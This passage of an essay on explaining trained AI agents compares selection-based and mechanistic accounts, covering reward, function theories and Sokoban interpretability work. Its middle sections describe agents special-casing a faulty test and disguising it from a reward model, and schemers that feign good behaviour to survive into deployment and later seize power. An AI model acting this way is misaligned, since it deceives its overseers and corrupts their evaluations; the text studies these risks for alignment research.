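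The stage of training matters. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) casts doubt on whether learning to fill in missing words could give a model a function that involves anything beyond text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), are more hopeful about later training on human feedback. If raters reward true answers, training favours outputs that match the world, and the model's states that help produce those outputs could gain the function of tracking the world.

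Training isn't the only possible source of purpose. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) list three others without choosing between them: what the designers intended, whatever counts as survival for the AI system, and the aims of the people and the AI considered together. They also give an example that shows why one might want such a source. A bank's neural network gives a customer called Lucie a credit score of 550, and she asks what makes that number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her every calculation without answering her question. Describing the training comes closer to an answer, because the same starting network could have learned to identify people's favourite films from the same data.

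### Selection and incentives

In *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, Sam Ringer argues that the reward in reinforcement learning goes to the training algorithm and never to the agent. Ringer therefore rejects the common description of reinforcement learning as a system of incentives, in which a network acts because it wants reward, just as a dog sits because it likes biscuits and expects to get one. Ringer suggests imagining a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the rest. The breeder eventually gets dogs that sit on command without ever giving one a biscuit.

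Ringer applies this to CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still headed right. If we assume the agent wanted the coin during training, its goal seems to have changed. If we assume instead that training selects behaviour, there is less to explain, because the reward favoured "go to the coin" and "go right" equally. But an incentive can be just as ambiguous. For example, a dog that has only ever earned biscuits by putting its paw on the number 6 may do so whatever the question is.

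The selection view helps to separate two risks. Training may reinforce bad behaviour because a human rater approved of it by mistake, which doesn't require the agent to have a goal. Training may also produce an agent that pursues a goal of its own and might deceive people deliberately. That goal might be to get more reward, although Ringer says it obviously won't be, since the agent never sees the reward. Zebras don't see their reproductive success either, and selection can still favour animals that act on something closely connected with it.

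### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) propose a specific method for working out which goals training would favour. They start with *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside an AI system that affect its actions. A robot might have one that makes it reach for trash whenever trash is near the centre of its view. If reaching for trash earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the pattern.

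A pattern's *influence* is how much difference it makes to what the system does. One way to measure this is to disable the pattern and compare the probabilities of the system's actions before and after:

$$\text{Influence} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{disabled}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose an agent reaches for a piece of trash with probability 0.8. If disabling the pattern lowers that probability to 0.1, the pattern's influence in that situation is about 1.15, but if the probability falls only to 0.75, the influence is about 0.007. Mallen and Shlegeris offer the formula only as an example, because researchers don't yet have a reliable way to decide what counts as one pattern. They say that training selects a pattern if the pattern gains influence.

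They define a *motivation* as a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome X. To predict how strongly training will select a motivation, they draw a graph of causes and effects. For an agent that writes software, a simple version is:

$$\text{actions} \to \left\{\begin{array}{l}\text{tests passed}\\ \text{reward-model score}\end{array}\right\} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence after release} \to \text{long-term effects}$$

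The reward model is a second network that predicts how highly people would rate the code. One finds X on the graph, works out what a competent agent would do to bring X about, and follows the arrows to see whether those actions would increase the pattern's influence after release.

X doesn't have to be a cause of reward. Suppose an agent wants high numbers in the log files where engineers record rewards. If its best option is to pass the tests, doing so will raise both the logged number and the reward, and training will strengthen the motivation. If the agent can edit the log files directly, doing so will raise the numbers without affecting the reward, so training won't strengthen the motivation. The motivation's fitness therefore depends on what the agent is able to do.

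### A coding agent with a faulty test

Suppose an agent has to write a calendar program, and its reward is the number of tests the program passes, out of ten, plus a score between 0 and 2 from a reward model. One of the tests wrongly requires February 2028 to have 28 days instead of 29.

An agent that wants correct code writes a program that passes nine tests. An agent that wants every test passed writes the same program but adds a special case that gives the wrong answer for February 2028. The reward model scores the second program slightly lower because the special case looks strange.

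| What the agent wants | Reward when all ten tests are sound | Reward when one test is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 | 9 + 1.5 = 10.5 |
| Every test passed | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 | 10 + 1.2 = 11.2 |

With sound tests, the two motivations produce the same program and earn the same reward, so training can't favour either. The faulty test gives the second agent an advantage of 0.7. That advantage doesn't depend on anyone wanting the special case, and the designers may not know that the test is faulty. The advantage would disappear if the reward model gave the special case a score of 0.5, and with a lower score, training would favour correct code.

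The two motivations can also compete inside one network. Suppose the network responds to a faulty test by writing correct code 90% of the time and adding a special case 10% of the time. Its average reward is 10.57, so adding a special case has an advantage of +0.63. In the toy policy used earlier for the mouse's moves, with a learning rate of 0.5, one episode with a special case raises the probability of adding one from 10% to about 16%. An episode with correct code has an advantage of only −0.07 and leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. But training can't reinforce a special case that the network never tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think this is why many current models finish training without learning tricks that would have earned more reward.

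### Three kinds of highly fit motivation

An agent could score even higher, earning 11.5 on every task, by passing the faulty test and disguising the special case so that the reward model doesn't penalise it. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of motivation that could lead to behaviour like this.

*Fitness-seekers* want influence after release, or something that closely causes it. The best-known kind is a reward-seeker, which wants a high reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 follow-up, describes several others. One cares only about the reward that follows its current action. When the only reward comes at the end of a task, as is standard for language models, this agent behaves exactly like one that cares about reward for the whole task. Another wants to keep its influence and would give up reward for it. Developers could tell this agent from a reward-seeker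 by honestly offering the system a high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker would accept even if this led the developers to retrain it, whereas the influence-seeker would refuse in order to look safe.

*Schemers* have a goal that their influence would later help them achieve. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in the distant future. It tries to get a high reward in training because that helps it survive into deployment, where it can pursue this goal. Almost any long-term goal would give an AI the same reason to seek reward, so schemers with very different goals could behave alike until they had a chance to take power.

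The third family consists of *kludges*, collections of narrow motivations that together earn a high reward. A coding agent might want tests to pass when it sees tests, and want to sound polite when a person will read its answer. Some of these motivations might be simple rules or habits with no goal behind them. Such an agent may do well on familiar tasks but have no suitable motivation for a new one, so varied training should favour more general motivations. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, though, one narrow motivation for each could be enough.

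Since all three families can earn the maximum reward, reward alone can't determine which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris add *priors*, their term for everything apart from selection that makes a motivation more or less likely. One is what the model learned from human text before reinforcement learning began. Another is simplicity, since a single goal that applies everywhere might take fewer parameters than a large collection of habits. Schemers may be more likely because so many long-term goals lead to scheming, but this argument only works if training is about equally likely to find each of those goals. A prior towards speed favours fitness-seekers, because they don't have to work out why reward would help with some further goal. Redwood Research adds that if this extra reasoning never affects what a schemer does in training, it may gradually disappear, turning the schemer into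 a fitness-seeker.

The paper compares this kind of selection to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on both the prior and the evidence. Training can still select a motivation that earns slightly less than the maximum reward if that motivation starts with a large enough advantage. An agent that wants correct code is a hopeful example, since developers can make that aim prominent before reinforcement learning starts.

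### Limits that the authors accept

"Motivation" in this model is only a way to describe and predict behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris don't claim that the network contains separate parts for motivations and beliefs. Their definition fits anything an AI could do, because one can always say that in each situation the system was motivated to take the action it took. That lets them describe goals and habits in the same terms, but it also means that finding a motivation that fits the behaviour is no evidence that the network represents a goal.

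A further problem is that a change in what an agent wants can earn the same reward as a change in what it believes. After losing reward for leaving out the special case, the calendar agent might come to want every test passed. Or it might still want to please its developers and come to believe that they like special cases. If the developers then said convincingly that they wanted correct answers, an agent with the new belief would stop adding special cases, but an agent with the new desire might not.

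The simple graph also leaves out what developers do between training and release. They test the system, and if they dislike the results, they change the training and try again. This should remove many reward-seekers, which tend to reveal themselves when offered a reward for misbehaving. It may also favour schemers that are good at passing these tests.

A more basic difficulty is that the order of events in training may matter. If an agent tries a crude trick early and loses reward for it, it may never try the subtle version that would have worked. Explaining the agent would then require following a long chain of changes, each depending on the last, and a graph of a single episode wouldn't help much. Mallen and Shlegeris find this somewhat plausible.

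In a comment on their post, Oliver Habryka pointed out that it also leaves out reflection. A capable system may think about its own motivations and revise them, and he expects this to be one of the main influences on what powerful AI systems want. Mallen has since agreed that this is a serious gap and that reflection might even be the dominant cause of what they want. If so, selection would explain how a system became able to reflect, but might explain little about the values it reached by reflecting.

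### One network instead of a population

Natural selection acts on a population, but training changes a single network. Garson's theory requires a population whose members draw on a common resource, so it isn't obvious that training gives anything a function. Ringer's example of a hundred dogs obscures this difficulty because the dogs are a population. It also obscures how much more direct training is than breeding, since a breeder doesn't need to know how a dog's brain works, whereas the gradient gives the direction in which to change every parameter.

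Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection doesn't need a population. In his account, it requires only that a system's features vary at random, that some states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. His main example is a lock with 23 lettered wheels and one correct combination. Finding the combination would take about $10^{25}$ years if someone spun all the wheels once a second, but about ten minutes if they left each wheel alone once it showed the right letter. The single lock reaches an extremely unlikely state because correct letters stay in place. Arthur discusses neural networks as another example.

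His first condition, variation, is hard to apply to gradient descent, which changes parameters in a calculated direction. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this the crucial difference from natural selection, but they argue that it doesn't matter to theories of function, since both processes provide a standard of normal and abnormal performance. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) argues that the variation comes from a network's random initial parameters, some of which training amplifies. Reinforcement learning has a clearer source of variation, because the agent chooses its actions partly at random and training strengthens the successful ones.

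The mathematics is also similar. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a population has a trait with a small advantage $s$. Arthur gives the standard equation for how fast the trait spreads (below, left). The equation on the right gives the average change in a simple policy that chooses between two actions, where $p$ is the probability of the better action and $\Delta r$ is how much more reward it earns.

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p(1-p) \qquad\qquad \frac{dp}{dt} \propto \Delta r\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

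In both cases the better option spreads faster when its advantage is larger, and it doesn't spread at all if $p$ is exactly zero. A rare but useful mutation grows by about the same percentage in each generation, however rare it is, but because of the square, a useful action grows by a smaller percentage the rarer it is. A rare action can therefore take a very long time to become common in training.

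Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, treats both processes as cases of one law:

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

The force $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance, $\mathbf{M}$ determines how far a force moves each trait or parameter, $\mathbf{b}$ covers other systematic changes such as momentum, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is random noise. In a population, $\mathbf{M}$ measures how much the members vary. As the members become more alike, the law approaches a rule for updating a single set of parameters, and the force approaches the gradient. A single network is a limiting case of a population in Frank's mathematics. But he derives the law from the Price equation, which he describes as simply a notation for change. Since the equation applies to any change, it can't show that training creates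 functions while erosion on a beach doesn't.

Garson's requirement of competition is a better test. At any junction, the probabilities of the mouse's possible moves must add up to 1, so "up" can become more likely only if "left" or another move becomes less likely. This resembles competition for a limited resource, and it fits Garson's view that an animal's behaviour can gain a function through trial and error. It is less clear that parts of the network compete. Some internal patterns may push towards different actions, but others may grow stronger together, as connections do under Hebb's rule, a case Garson excludes.

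A defender of selection explanations doesn't have to accept Garson's requirement. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note, some prominent theories, including Shea's, allow learning to give a state its meaning without any selection process. On these theories, it matters much less whether gradient descent is really selection. The causal claim also remains true if we avoid the word "function". The mouse still tends to go to the corner because going there led to reward.

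### The same network with a different history

If functions and goals depend on history, two identical networks can differ in what they are for. Suppose Butlin's mimic ended up with the same parameters as DQN. The two would respond identically to every possible screen, yet Butlin would have to say that only DQN goes through the door in order to reach the chest. Cappelen and Dever mention the same worry about Swampman, whose states would have no content. They call this an arguably bad result.

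Butlin accepts the consequence that a newly formed Swampman isn't yet an agent. He also argues that the obvious alternative, looking only at what happens at the moment of choice, has trouble distinguishing DQN from AlexNet, because neither does much reasoning before it responds. He thinks we can only understand why their outputs have such different explanations by looking at how the two systems learned.

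His reply works well for the question of why a network has its tendencies. If two identical keys open a lock, one because a locksmith cut it to fit and the other by coincidence, we can reasonably explain their shapes differently. The mimic is a harder case because its resemblance to DQN isn't an accident. It goes through the door because DQN did, and DQN did so because this led to the chest. Millikan's theory gives functions to things copied from earlier things that succeeded, so it might let the mimic's tendency inherit a function from DQN's. Butlin could agree to that and still deny that the mimic has a goal. But then the two differ in the kind of learning they went through, not in whether later rewards help explain what they do.

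Selection explanations have an advantage when agents behave alike but may work differently inside. If researchers train two maze agents from different random initial parameters, the trained agents will have different parameters, and their parts may work differently. Both may still go to the corner where the cheese was during training. An explanation based on internal computation might need a separate account for each network, whereas the cheese's position in training explains their shared behaviour.

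Training history helps people predict what a network will do because they usually know how they trained it but not how its millions of parameters will behave. Someone with complete knowledge of the parameters could predict a single move without the history.

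## The case for explaining agents by their internal computation

Training can favour agents that get a lot of reward without producing an agent that tries to get reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward is better understood as shaping the computations inside a network. On this view, to predict what an agent will do, we should ask which computations its training has built.

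Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds, and each press updates the robot's network. While the robot works, its network processes information about rubbish, bins and its own arm, so the updates strengthen the link between seeing rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot becomes capable enough to work out what the button does. Turner sees no reason to expect it to start pressing the button, because no update has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of updates. A robot that aims at tidiness might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying up.

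Turner answers the objection that training selects for reward by pointing out that evolution selected for reproductive success but didn't produce animals that mainly pursue it. If whoever presses the reward button never makes a mistake, training also selects just as strongly for getting rubbish into the bin as for getting reward. Some algorithms have been proven to always reach the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action. Turner points out that a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself.

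Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but soon corrected this, because updates can also build new computations. The essay analyses agents trained from scratch by methods like the one that trained the mouse, not agents that start as language models. In 2025 Turner conceded that a model that has already learned about reward from text could perform computations about reward early enough for training to reinforce them.

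### Is a lower loss a reason?

The main reply came from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in the comments on the essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. The two policies differ whenever the reward is imperfect, as with the faulty test in the calendar example. Gradient descent works by reducing a *loss*, a number that is lower when performance is better. Christiano therefore thought that if one model has a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find it, though he accepted that this isn't a theorem.

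Turner answered that this argument gives a reason why something should happen but not the chain of causes that produces it. One would have to describe how a series of small updates turns a robot that processes information about rubbish into one that chooses actions for the sake of the button. Christiano thought this doubt would apply equally to things that training does achieve. GPT-3, an early large language model, presumably didn't start out processing the meanings of words, so one could also ask how gradient descent got it to begin. Turner thought the cases differed because GPT-3's training gave it the right answer each time, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen what an agent tries.

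Two other commenters made the disagreement more precise. Steve Byrnes suggested that if reward and success at the task go together early in training, an agent may adopt success as its goal and then avoid experiences that would change that goal. Lukas Finnveden thought this less plausible if reward differs slightly from success almost all the time. When human raters supply the reward, for example, an AI could nearly always get slightly more of it by working out what the raters will like. Christiano's argument is strongest in that situation, because agents that think about reward keep getting slightly more of it throughout training. The argument does not apply where pursuing reward and pursuing success always earn the same reward.

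A comparison of losses also can't reveal how a particular network works. To find that out, someone has to examine it.

### Parts, activities and interventions

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives an example of a mechanistic explanation from language models. After the text "ABABA", a model may predict "B". One component finds an earlier "A", and another identifies what came after it. The components are the parts, these operations are their activities, and the way they work together is their organisation.

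Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use "mechanistic" in four ways, the loosest of which covers all research on interpreting AI. The strictest requires evidence that internal states cause the output, not just correlate with it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that such an explanation shows how people could change or control the behaviour. Intervening on the internal states is therefore a way to test the explanation as well as to use it.

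Another way to test an explanation is to rebuild the mechanism from it. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes how Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied the part of an image classifier that responds to curves. They sorted the units in its first five layers into families and traced the connections between them. Early units respond to simple patterns of light and dark, later units combine these into lines, and still later units combine the lines into curves. The researchers then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this description. Its curve units responded much like the trained ones.

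With a complete list of a network's parameters, we could compute its output for any input, but nobody could learn much from reading the list. The description of the curve units leaves out most of the parameters, which raises the question of when a simpler description is still true of the network.

### Swapping a variable

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a theory called *causal abstraction* to define when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. Roughly, it does if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

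Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for AA and BB, because the objects match within both pairs, and yes for AB and CD, because they match in neither. The answer is no for AA and BC, because the objects match only in the first pair. One algorithm for this task checks whether the objects in the first pair match, does the same for the second pair, and compares the two results.

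The following network, a simplified version of theirs, does the task for pairs of zeros and ones. Its inputs are $x_1, x_2$ for the first pair and $x_3, x_4$ for the second:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$

$$h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

$$y = |(h_1 + h_2) - (h_3 + h_4)|$$

The network answers "yes" if $y$ is 0 and "no" if $y$ is 1. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together encode the result of the first check, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ the result of the second. In each case, equal values mean that the pair being checked matches.

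To test this, one runs the network on two inputs, then repeats the first run with $h_3$ and $h_4$ replaced by their values from the second run.

| Run | Inputs | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 and 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | no |
| Second | 0, 0 and 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | no |
| First, after the swap | 1, 0 and 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes |

According to the algorithm, the swap should change the answer to "yes", because both checks now report a pair that doesn't match. Neither original run gave that answer, so the swap can't simply have copied it from one run to the other. A table listing all sixteen possible inputs with their answers would behave identically on every normal run, but it would have no obvious part to swap.

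The general condition is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network and $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm. $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching change to the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. The equation means that changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same result as changing the algorithm and running that. It has to hold for every intervention in the chosen set.

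Geiger and colleagues also use the example to explain when an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. After the swap, $h_3$ and $h_4$ misrepresent the second pair by indicating a mismatch when both of its inputs are 1, so the network gives the wrong answer.

Trained networks are harder to interpret because training tends to spread one piece of information over many units. Geiger and other researchers trained a network on this task but couldn't match the algorithm's steps to groups of individual units. They succeeded after rotating the coordinates describing a layer's activity, so that each step corresponded to a combination of units.

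Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if such translations can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions any network that does a task implements every algorithm for it. Claiming that a network uses one algorithm instead of another would then be empty. Geiger and colleagues respond that an explanation should also help predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried. For instance, if a child has learned the three-step algorithm with faces, she should be able to do the task with arrows. A translation contrived to fit a fixed set of inputs gives no reason to expect this. Simple translations, such as rotations, seem more likely to pick out states that the network uses, but Geiger and colleagues don't offer a general rule for which translations to allow.

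### Planning in Sokoban

Researchers have used this approach to find out whether an agent plans. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a type of network called a DRC to play Sokoban. The training was *model-free*, meaning they didn't build in a model for predicting the result of each move. The agent still played very well, and it solved more levels when given extra time before its first move.

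That looks like planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They looked for all three in a DRC they had trained.

The network's memory consists of grids that line up with the board, so each square has its own set of numbers. Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square, if it ever did. They did the same for the agent's own movements. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes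 to targets. The predictions became more accurate while the researchers made the agent wait for five steps. In some levels, a route that ran into an obstacle was replaced by a longer one that worked.

To test whether the agent acted on these plans, the researchers designed 25 levels where it could walk a short or a long route, and 25 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each kind. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then changed the numbers on the relevant squares so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the longer walk in 90–99% of cases and by the longer push in 56–81%, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed. With random changes of about the same size, the figures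 were 28–34% and 4–32%. The results for random changes varied widely, and each set of 200 levels comes from only 25 designs, but the gap is large in every layer.

The evidence that the agent *evaluates* plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples of plans changing. A probe can show that a plan is present without showing how the network made it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by examining the weights of another DRC.

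### How the network builds a plan

This network's memory contains 96 grids, called channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected each one and identified 59 as *path channels*, which hold the plan. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high value on a square means a box there will move down. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later moves, so the plan can include two boxes passing through the same square in different directions at different times.

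The network builds a path with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. It first places high values next to boxes and targets. *Plan-extension kernels* then copy a high value to the next square in the channel's direction, which is where a push would move the box. Other kernels make the path turn or extend it backwards from the target, and the two ends grow until they meet.

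If a path reaches a wall, the wall produces a negative value. The same kernels carry this value back along the path, erasing the path so that another can form. When one square has values for two directions, each lowers the other until only the stronger remains. Other channels extract the agent's next move from the finished plan.

The researchers checked this account in several ways:

- **Erasing memory.** Clearing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The difference isn't just due to the number of channels, because clearing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%.
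- **Changing the next move.** In a test on 10,000 moves, editing the box channels made the agent take a different move of the researchers' choosing 86.3% of the time. Editing the agent-movement channels worked only 53.2% of the time, which the researchers put down to these channels having no effect while the agent is pushing a box.
- **Removing the effect of walls.** In one level, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive. The network then planned a route straight through the wall. In a larger test, the same kind of change stopped the path from being erased in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9% for the short-term ones.

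The account also explains why the agent, which trained on boards 10 squares wide, fails on a certain zigzag level once the board is more than 15 squares wide. The values in the path channels fade as a path gets longer, so the two ends never join. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain these values by 1.2, and the agent then solved the zigzag on boards up to 25 squares wide. If they had known only that training rewarded finished levels, they would have had little idea which weights to change.

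Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, also developed path channels and plan-extension kernels, so the mechanistic explanation didn't have to start again with each new network, as the previous section suggested it might. All five have the same architecture, though, and a different kind of network might learn another method. The explanation is also incomplete. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another.

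### What the reward left open

The agent received +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step. An agent that chose the same moves out of habit would have received the same reward, because the reward depends on what happens on the board and not on how the network chooses its moves. The reward alone was therefore not enough to tell whether the agent had learned to plan.

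The agent trained on 900,000 levels, which is a lot to memorise, so someone who favours selection explanations could reasonably argue that we might have predicted a general method. But this argument relies on the variety of the levels and the limits of the network as well as the reward. It also leaves open which general method the network would learn. Broad rules of thumb can be general too, and nothing in the scoring implies that paths should grow from both ends.

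The agent is penalized for each step, and it usually takes the shortest path. A short path normally wins because its two ends meet sooner. The values in the path channels don't reflect length, so the agent isn't comparing lengths, as the penalty might suggest. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two half-built paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each path needed two more squares to reach the target, the agent took the longer one. When they changed the starting point so that the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter path.

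The researchers had to set up this situation artificially, so the agent may seldom make that mistake in ordinary play. But the experiment distinguishes between two descriptions that fit the agent's normal behaviour equally well, "takes the shortest path" and "takes the path that connects first". Training rewarded the first, but the network computes something closer to the second. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a harmless difference between what the agent learned to value and what its reward measured.

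### Do mechanisms presuppose purposes?

The names in these explanations seem to describe what the parts are for. A "curve detector" is for detecting curves, and a "path channel" is for holding a path. The researchers also chose to explain how the agent solves levels rather than other effects of its computation, such as heating the computer. If they chose this because the agent is for solving levels, their explanation relies on a purpose from the start.

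In *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, Garson claims that a mechanism in biology always serves a function. The body has mechanisms for digesting food and fighting infection, but it has no mechanism for getting a disease, which happens when a mechanism for something else is disrupted. In *Putting History Back into Mechanisms*, Garson adds that because functions depend on history, mechanisms do too. The heart of Swampman, a duplicate of a person formed by chance, would therefore pump blood without containing a mechanism *for* pumping. In another essay, Garson concludes that "teleology is part of the essence of mechanism". Some people who apply the idea of mechanism to AI also link it to function. Rabiza, for example, calls neural networks "teleofunctional mechanisms", defined by their purposes.

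If Garson is right, mechanistic explanations of trained agents aren't an alternative to selection explanations, because calling something a mechanism requires knowing what training selected.

A defender of mechanistic explanation can reply with Cummins's causal-role functions, which require only that someone wants to explain a certain ability. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that there is no single correct way to divide a neural network into parts, and that the best division depends on whether a researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. On this view, "path channel" is short for the causal claim that changing these values changes where the boxes go. That claim would be just as true of a network that came about by chance.

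The zigzag level supports this reply. Taufeeque and colleagues explained the agent's failure there as they explained its successes, by how values behave in the path channels. The network was doing what it always does, on a board too big for it. Garson could describe the failure as a disruption of the mechanism for solving levels, although nothing in the network had broken. Researchers could explain the failure without first deciding what the network was for.

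It is harder to base malfunction on an investigator's interests. Suppose a fault permanently sets the agent's "box right" channels to zero. Cummins's theory implies that these channels have no job to fail at, and it implies the same about a heart that can no longer pump, though we would naturally say that the channels no longer do their job. The investigator could say that they don't do what she wants. But they would do what someone who wanted the agent to lose wants, and it would be odd if the same channels were broken for one person and working for the other.

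Geiger and colleagues' account of misrepresentation offers some help. When the experimenters altered the values at a wall and the network planned a route through it, the path channels indicated a push that couldn't happen. The plan was wrong about the board, no matter who was looking at it. The channels could misrepresent the board because they otherwise still played their usual role, which gives their values meaning. If the "box right" channels are permanently stuck at zero, they no longer carry information about pushes to the right, so they can't misrepresent those pushes.

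Other theories define malfunction by a standard that lies outside the damaged network but doesn't depend on its history. *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions* (2023) holds that a part's function is what parts of its type typically contribute to a larger system. The "box right" channels would then be malfunctioning because the matching channels in the other four networks still work. But if training had left the same fault in all five, none would count as faulty. *Teleological Functions* (2021) defends the goal-contribution account and claims that it allows for malfunction in artefacts as well as organisms. An artefact's goals presumably come from the people who make or use it, so this account depends again on the designers' purpose.

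For ordinary artefacts, this is a minor drawback. As Garson observes, a camera is malfunctioning if it can't do what its manufacturer made it for. The manufacturer also designed the shutter and the lens for particular jobs, but nobody designed the path channels. The people who trained the agent wanted it to solve levels and didn't know that these channels existed. They can say that the agent as a whole is failing, and they can call a channel faulty in the sense that repairing it would help. The most direct way to justify saying that the channel itself has a job it is failing to do is to appeal to its training, which kept the channel because boxes reached their targets when it worked.

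Predicting the damaged agent's behaviour doesn't require any of these standards. The network can't extend a path to the right with nothing in the "box right" channels, which is enough to explain why it leaves some boxes where they are.

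## The case for keeping both explanations

The path channels explain how the Sokoban agent finds a route, and its training explains why it has path channels. A person can believe both explanations. Biologists have long had a similar choice between explaining an animal's behaviour by its body and by its evolution, and many have decided they don't have to choose.

In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started flying south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes and considered them equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects, so it would starve if it stayed for the winter. Unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, the warbler had inherited a disposition to migrate in response to certain signals. The shortening days had made it ready to leave. Finally, a mass of cold air arrived that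 day.

Mayr called the short days, the cold air and the state of the bird's body *proximate causes*, because they acted on this bird at the time. He called the lack of food in winter and the inherited disposition *ultimate causes*, which go back through thousands of generations of natural selection. He thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing which kind of cause each side meant. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that even the youngest tadpole, which can't live on land, will grow legs if someone feeds it thyroid gland. Loeb's experiment showed what makes legs grow, but it didn't explain why frogs respond to thyroid this way. Similarly, a researcher who redirects the mouse by editing its internal states hasn't refuted the claim that it goes to the corner because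 the cheese used to be there.

*The evolutionary significance of proximate causes*, an overview of Mayr's influence, treats this part of his view as uncontroversial but criticises him for separating the two kinds of cause too strictly. The criticism applies fairly strongly to reinforcement learning, where an agent's own choices determine what training can reinforce. How the network works at one stage of training therefore affects what training selects later, and a full explanation of why the agent does something would include many explanations of how it worked at earlier stages.

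### Four questions about the mouse

Two years after Mayr's article, Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the modern study of animal behaviour, set out four questions to ask about a behaviour: how it works, how it develops during the animal's life, how it helps the animal survive and reproduce, and how it evolved. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed asking versions of all four about machines in *Machine behaviour* (2019). They point out that one can explain a bird's song by what the bird learned or by the history of its species, and that a complete understanding requires both.

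For the maze agent, a good explanation of the mechanism would identify the internal states that track the cheese or the corner and show how they change the probability of each move. It would also mention the image the network receives, since the same network behaves differently in different mazes. The comparison with animals is closest here, though the network is easier to study because a researcher can put it back in the same maze a thousand times and change one number each time.

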